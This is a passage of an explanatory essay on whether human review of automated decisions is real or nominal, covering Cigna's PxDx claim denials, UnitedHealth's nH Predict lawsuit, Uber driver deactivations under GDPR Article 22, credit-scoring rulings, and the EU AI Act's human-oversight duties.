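PxDx could add quick reviews where Cigna had previously done none. An ordinary medical denial passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test than to question it. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Staff estimated that adding the test to PxDx would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million. Because that is only about $135 per denial, denying these claims would be worthwhile only if the doctor's review cost very little.

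### One hundred hours

According to documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one person.

One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 2,950 per working day. At the average pace, this would have taken her about an hour a day. Spending one minute on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken Cigna's doctors 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full time for those two months.

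In 1.2 seconds, a person can read about five words. A doctor who knew the coverage policy by heart could perhaps see that a vitamin D test had been submitted with the code for a sore knee, but could not find out whether someone had typed the wrong code, what symptoms had prompted the test or what earlier tests had shown. More time alone would not have helped, because the doctors did not have the patients' records. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

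Doctors may have read some claims more closely than the average suggests. But if a doctor spent a full minute on one claim in every hundred, the other 99 would get 0.6 seconds each. A doctor could also reasonably make one decision for 50 identical claims, such as chemical peels billed with the same cosmetic diagnosis. ProPublica does not report how Cigna sorted its batches, so it is unclear how often this was possible. Even then, the doctor would be confirming that the policy excludes a type of claim, without considering whether any of the 50 patients was an exception. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirement that reviews be objective and flexible.

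One of the claims Dopke denied was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would have been hard without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. A commentary in RACmonitor, *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, argues that this was a poor case to build the story on, but accepts that insurers deny claims they should pay. The case also shows that a slower reviewer can still reach a decision that an outside doctor rejects.

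Cigna estimated in one document that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would be about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials. Appeals therefore cannot show what share of wrong denials the signing doctors catch, and neither ProPublica nor Cigna has published that figure.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna says that PxDx exists to pay doctors faster. By its account, the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it processes. Cigna says PxDx denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. It adds that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that a provider in its network should not bill the patient for a claim that PxDx rejects. Cigna (2023) repeated this defence in a July press release, three days after patients sued.

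Those points limit the harm a wrong denial can do, but they don't establish that doctors reviewed the denials. The 94 per cent are claims that no doctor needs to see. The dispute is about what happened to the 300,000 denials, which would be the other 6 per cent of about five million claims if the same share applied in early 2022.

Cigna says that medical directors review every claim with mismatched codes. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in the patients' lawsuit, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could then approve the denial. They called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but did not provide another. But Muney had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials. He still defended the system because he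 thought it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny and that manual review would only add expense.

Cigna also compares PxDx to Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people, which rejects bills that lack an accepted diagnosis code. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded bills but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. The difference matters because refusing a claim on medical grounds triggers the duty to have a doctor review it.

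In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted that it had used PxDx to decide whether services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, since it applies a fixed rule to each pair of codes. It is a simple lookup table, not AI in the usual modern sense, but it was enough to raise the problem of claimed versus actual human control.

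### What the court has decided about PxDx

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order does not establish how Cigna's doctors behaved.

The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to deny the claims. Drozd disagreed, holding that an algorithm's decision does not become a medical director's merely because "a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of an existing California law that lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional refuse care as medically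 unnecessary. He added that the doctors, at 1.2 seconds per claim, allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. He also found that the claims of three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had not gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a distinctive letter and that these three had received none, and the patients offered no contrary evidence. Patients may find it hard to tell from a denial how much human review their claim received.

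By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two of the original patients remained as plaintiffs, and the court had not yet decided whether they could represent a wider class. The parties proposed to finish arguing that question in March 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

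### UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

The main lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a system its subsidiary naviHealth developed to estimate how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, belonged to UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the federal government pays to provide Medicare benefits. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) reports that they consider the system too rigid. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg in May 2022.

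*AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the plan materials promised coverage decisions by clinicians. The plaintiffs allege that the forecast overrode doctors' judgement, and that managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of it and disciplined those who did not. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, a single extra day would exceed it. If it applied to an average, employees could allow one patient more time but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

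The two cases therefore concern different conditions for human control. Cigna's doctors allegedly lacked time and information. naviHealth's employees might have had the full medical record and an hour to read it, but they allegedly lacked the authority to disagree with the forecast.

UnitedHealth has said publicly that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that doctors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly every allegation but admits that Lokken's plan did not cover the services he received after the denial.

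The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate", as Mealey's reported in *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). They base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and say that about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have rechecked the other 9,980, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent even if both figures are right.

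The court has not decided how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. It dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own plans, according to a summary by the legal database Midpage (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). In March 2026, a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' document requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth must disclose records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors (Albarazi, *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*, 2026). In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court had not certified a class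 by then.

If those records show that payment nearly always stopped close to the predicted day, staff may have been following the forecast, but an accurate forecast would produce the same pattern. Cases where patients recovered more slowly than expected would be more informative, because coverage should have lasted longer than predicted if clinicians were really deciding.

### The rules that followed

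In 2024, California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to judge medical necessity. Cigna therefore could not avoid the law by arguing that PxDx only sorts codes. Federal regulators tightened the Medicare Advantage rules at about the same time, and other states have since adopted their own laws.

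| Rule | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | January 2024 | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise reviews each medical-necessity denial. The plan must consider the patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. |
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a competent, licensed clinician may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. |
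| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly". |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial. |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Mid-2026 | A medical director reviews each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent judgement. |

Federal guidance from February 2024 allows Medicare Advantage plans to use software like nH Predict to help predict a patient's length of stay. A plan may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must first assess the patient's current condition.

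The state laws leave large gaps. Federal law mostly exempts Medicare Advantage plans from state regulation. It also exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves from state insurance law, even if an insurer such as Cigna handles the claims. A patient in California may therefore have no protection under SB 1120.

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to report how long doctors spend on a denial, how often they reject the software's suggestion or how many wrongful denials they catch. California and Arizona require more than a clinician's signature. They also specify what the clinician must consider or how, which brings them closer to the European idea of meaningful human involvement. But a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can still state that they considered each patient. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their software's performance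 periodically, but it has no equivalent requirement for doctors.

A separate federal rule comes closest to measuring the process. From 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and some other insurers must publish how many requests for advance approval they deny, how many they approve on appeal, and the average time from request to decision. That time includes waiting, so a request that sits in a queue for three days and then gets one second of a doctor's attention counts as three days. The rule also covers only approvals sought before treatment, so it would miss PxDx.

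Insurers could supply better figures. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. A regulator could ask for such records, along with the time spent on each case. Review time alone would be a weak measure, in insurance as in military targeting, because a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. The regulator could also have independent doctors recheck a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, which would show how many wrongful denials doctors had signed.

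## Uber's deactivated drivers and the legal test of human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or cutting off someone's income. Uber drivers have relied on it to challenge the closure of their accounts, and judges have had to decide whether Uber's staff had really reviewed those closures.

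Software may make such a decision alone if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. It must also tell them that software made the decision and explain the logic involved.

If an employee really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply and the company needs none of these exceptions. European regulators anticipated that companies might appoint a reviewer in name only. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), their guidelines require the reviewer's involvement to be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Lawyers call this meaningful human involvement or meaningful human intervention.

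Companies still have a strong incentive to say that an employee reviewed each decision, because they may then avoid the duties to justify and explain decisions made by software alone. The person affected usually sees only the final message and cannot tell whether an employee was involved.

### Uber's account of its reviews

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a case summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told each driver that the decision was final, and only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

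Uber described its procedure to the courts like this:

1. Software checks drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flags possible fraud.
2. A specialist risk team investigates the flag. Its internal protocols require it to consider facts beyond the software's output.
3. Two members of the team must agree before Uber closes the account.

Uber's stated level of automation for closing an account was therefore approve-each-step, with two approvers. On paper, this was stricter than Cigna's system, which required only one doctor to sign.

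In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description and found that there had been meaningful human intervention, the Dutch law firm De Clercq reports. A month later, in a separate case, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of British drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021).

A second approver helps only if the two people review each case independently. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 drivers and each reviewer would clear 30 of them. If their judgements are independent, they clear 51 between them, because the second reviewer clears 30 per cent of the 70 drivers the first did not. If one copies the other, they clear 30. If both accept the software's flags, they clear nobody, though Uber could still say that two people had agreed on every case.

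### What the Court of Appeal looked for

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had closed three of the four accounts by automated means alone. The court found that Uber had not shown its staff's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

The court wanted to know how the staff had influenced the decisions, but Uber did not explain. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary of the judgment, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

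The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

The court ruled that Uber had failed to show what its staff did, not that they had ignored the files. This is a weaker finding about the facts but a useful rule for drivers, because only the company has the records. A protocol requiring employees to investigate is evidence of the stated level of human control, but figures on how often an investigation changed the outcome would have been evidence of the actual level.

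An interview is an imperfect sign of real review. One employee could interview a driver and still follow the software, and another could use GPS records to clear a driver without calling anyone. But an interview does give the reviewer information that the software did not have.

### The order to explain

The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how it had weighted them, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons for their dismissal. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. The court replied that these concerns might justify withholding some details, but not everything.

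Six months later, on 5 October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the automated part, and had again argued that the dismissals were not automated. At €4,000 a day, the penalty had reached €584,000, equivalent to 146 days, and the court refused to cap it. Uber maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

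The Court of Appeal decided two related cases on the same day in April, one against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. Drivers wanted to know how the companies allocated rides, set prices and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud, and the court granted most of their requests. In 2021, a lower court had already ordered Ola to explain a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe that as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

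The Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The Dutch court's reading gives companies more reason to claim that a person reviewed a decision, since a company that proves real human involvement also avoids this duty to explain.

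### Suspensions that nobody reviewed

The 2023 appeal concerned permanent account closures. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly over temporary suspensions and drivers with low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, said in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) that nobody at Uber was involved when the system suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings.

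Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes fraud suspensions, which could be far more numerous.

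Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final decision. The company has stopped the practices at issue, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board.

Temporary suspensions show why a company should say when its human reviews happen. According to Uber, a person approved each permanent account closure, but a fraud flag could block a driver immediately. If the risk team clears the driver the next morning, the review has come in time to prevent a permanent closure, but the driver has already lost a night's earnings.

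### When a score is the decision

Two organisations can also split a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept secret how it weighted each factor, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

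In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise be left without adequate legal protection, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender could not explain a formula it had never seen.

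The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when an employee at the lender presses "refuse". The court did not set a percentage for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

A high refusal rate is not conclusive by itself, because most of the files may have been weak. Comparing applicants with the same score but different files would help. If those with savings and a steady job are refused as often as those without, the files probably make no difference.

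Uber produced its fraud flags itself, whereas in the SCHUFA case a separate lender used the score. A driver could still make the same argument by showing that Uber nearly always closed an account after flagging it, though the SCHUFA ruling does not settle whether that would succeed.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the same court set out what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's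 interests against the customer's.

A useful explanation for a dismissed driver might be that the software counted 12 unusual detours in a week and would not have flagged the driver for fewer than eight. The driver could then check whether the 12 detours had happened and why.

Regulators and courts have continued to apply Article 22 to credit scoring. PPC Land (2026) reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled certain automated credit indicators unlawful, and that two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores.

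### The UK test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, or using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

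The Act also allows companies to make most significant decisions by software alone. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, the company must inform the person, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the decision.

A British company therefore has less reason to pretend that a person reviewed the decision, since it can openly automate it and offer these safeguards. But a person may see the case only after the driver has lost the account and complained. Few people complain, judging by Cigna's own estimate of appeals. In 2023 James Farrar, the drivers' union leader, said of an earlier bill that the government was "dismantling the few protections workers do have" against automated decisions.

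The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, gave more detail in its earlier guidance on AI and data protection. Under that guidance, reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 would similarly require reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use that power when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land.

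### Two invented reviewers

Suppose the council closes a bridge on a driver's usual route, and the ride-hailing company's software flags him for taking 12 long detours in a week.

Marta has the GPS traces, the passengers' comments and the driver's explanation. She has 20 minutes to review the case and can clear the driver without asking anyone. Jonas sees a fraud score of 87 out of 100 and a recommendation to close the account. He has to finish 60 cases an hour and needs his manager's permission to reject a recommendation.

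Jonas's review would fail the European and British tests however conscientious he was, because his screen shows nothing about the bridge, he has one minute, and he cannot change the decision himself. Cigna's doctors, with their 1.2-second reviews, were in a similar position.

Marta has what she needs, but her involvement is meaningful only if she uses it. If she closes the account without opening the file, her review is as symbolic as his. To show that her review was meaningful, the company would need records of what she opened and considered, and the reasons for her decision.

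The Amsterdam court found that reversal figures were missing, but such figures could mislead if a company didn't also give the reasons for the reversals. Jonas might get permission to clear the 5 per cent of drivers with the lowest scores. That would give him a respectable number of reversals, but the software could have produced the same result with a slightly higher threshold. Marta's reversals would be better evidence of human review if they rested on facts that the score left out, such as the bridge.

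She might also go a month without reversing a decision because the software happened to be right. Planting errors in the files would test whether she was still reading them.

Real jobs often fall between these two. A reviewer might have the full file but only two minutes to read it, or plenty of time but a manager who discourages reversals. Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act specifies how much time a reviewer must have.

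### The business case against more review

Review costs money. Suppose the software flags 10,000 drivers a month, 500 of them wrongly. At 15 minutes per flag and €30 per hour of staff time, reviewing every flag takes 2,500 hours and costs €75,000. If reviewers clear half of the wrongly flagged drivers, the company pays €300 for each mistake it corrects, and more if reviewers also let some real fraudsters back in.

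A careful review costs little compared with the three months' income a driver would otherwise lose, but a lot compared with the €40 a driver loses from a two-hour block. The case for careful review is therefore much stronger for permanent closures than for every brief suspension. However, the driver bears most of the loss from a wrongful closure while the company pays for the review, so a company that counts only its own costs will review too little.

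Human review also takes time, and a driver who is cheating passengers can continue while the case waits in a queue. If the company suspects violence, few people would want it to wait. An instant block is harder to justify for inflated fares, because the company can often refund the passenger later.

In a Dutch collective action, Stichting WIE International, a foundation representing drivers, argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set pay and allocate rides. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, cites a preliminary estimate that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Uber sets fares too quickly and too often for an employee to approve each one while a passenger waits. If the foundation is right about the harm, people would have to review the pricing rules and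 their effects on drivers' earnings instead.

Companies can also argue that reviewers often add little. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the planted commands. If a law requires a person in every case and a company can't afford more staff, it may just end up with more people like Jonas. This is a good argument against treating a signature as proof of review, but a weaker one against giving reviewers the file and the time to read it, which the experiment did not test.

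### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could do the job. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could do the job would no longer prevent the company from using software alone.

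The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an app-based worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

| Rule | When software may decide alone |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 today | If necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent |
| Commission's proposal | On the same grounds, but a contract can qualify even if a person could have decided |
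| UK Act of 2025 | In most cases, with safeguards afterwards |
| Platform Work Directive | Never, for restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account |

Some businesses support the Commission's change and want Article 22 to cover only decisions with serious and lasting effects. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal abandons a prohibition that has limited exceptions.

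At first, the member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 in their draft of February 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until a new text agreed by Parliament and the Council takes effect.

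## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan, and AI in some products, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR mostly stops applying once a person really makes the decision, but the AI Act's duty still applies. For example, a bank must arrange human oversight of high-risk credit software even if an employee decides every loan.

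The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 covers what the provider must make possible, and Article 26 covers what the deployer must do. The EU planned to apply both from August 2026 but has postponed them to December 2027 or later. No authority has enforced them yet, so the best evidence on whether they will work comes from experiments with people doing similar reviews.

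### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which means testing it before sale is not enough (European Commission, *Article 14*, official copy of the text as of July 2026).

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a company that sells a screening tool to advise employers on job applicants should probably expect some busy employers to let it reject applicants by itself.

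Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a button for rejecting a recommendation. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained recruiter recheck a sample of rejected applicants.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

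| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example with a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems | The recruiter knows that the tool handles career breaks badly |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept the tool's ranking |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a score of 62 means |
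| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter interviews someone the tool ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | The recruiter halts the tool before it sends 300 rejections |

Article 14(4)(b) names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of the bias. A recruiter who has taken a training course on it may still accept the 200th ranking without reading the application.

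Article 14 covers information, competence and authority fairly well. It does not mention time, although a recruiter with nine seconds per applicant can do little with even a good explanation and the power to override. It also does not specify a level of automation. A provider can comply by letting a person stop the system at any time, if that suits the risk, and for most systems nobody has to approve each output.

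Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of them can be the person operating the system.

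As with Uber's two approvers, the second check adds little unless it is independent. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In those fields, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### The deployer's duties and the fines

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, though the article does not define the term. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months. If they use the system to make or assist decisions about people, they must tell those people.

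Police who use biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a suspect must also generally request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review. They may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

Chapter XII of the Act sets out the fines. Providers or deployers that breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list of punishable breaches does not name Article 14, but it does name Article 16, which obliges providers to make sure that their systems meet the requirements in the section that contains Article 14.

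A company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for failing to arrange oversight and up to €20 million for misleading an inspector about it. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000 for the first offence and €100,000 for the second. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, which may matter for systems that assess benefit claims.

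### The postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates in July 2026, days before the original deadline.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
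| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The exemption for older systems is generous. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool for years without meeting Article 14, and the employers who use it are exempt from Article 26. Software companies update their products often, so how long a tool stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

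The regulation attributes the delay to standards and guidance running late and to countries being late in appointing national authorities. Harmonised standards translate a legal duty into specific technical steps, and regulators presume that a company following them complies with the law. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the postponement should give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties begin. The amended Act also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The provision sets no deadline for these, but it requires separate guidelines on overlaps with product safety law by August 2027.

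In the meantime, companies can consult national guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on human oversight that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who had run the 2019 risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, doubts that this kind of duty protects people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the available evidence suggests people do badly. He also argued that such policies can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that an employee will check its output. The agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility when the employee misses a mistake.

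Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would get to review both before the agency could go ahead.

The AI Act partly meets this objection because high-risk systems must also satisfy other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Article 14 treats oversight as especially relevant to the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires evidence that overseers catch mistakes. Green's proposal does, and that is the part of it that would test how much control overseers actually have.

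### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a three-stage experiment to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

First, 528 people recruited in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work. Each also received a sum of money that tripled in value and chose how much to give back, which stood in for repaying a loan.

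The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and came to favour men strongly and Germans somewhat.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. About a third had no AI, a third saw a fair model's recommendations and a third saw a generic model's. The researchers told participants with AI which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

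Participants were just as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Participants often went against the model rather than rubber-stamping its grades. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Following the model would have earned most of them more money, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software.

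A tool with only a weak influence on decisions can still produce discrimination if it always favours the same group. Suppose a recruiter hires one applicant from each of 1,000 pairs, each made up of an equally good man and woman, and the tool always recommends the man. If the recruiter follows it 55 per cent of the time, the company hires 550 men and 450 women. The recruiter has overruled the tool in 45 per cent of cases, a rate that would look like excellent oversight.

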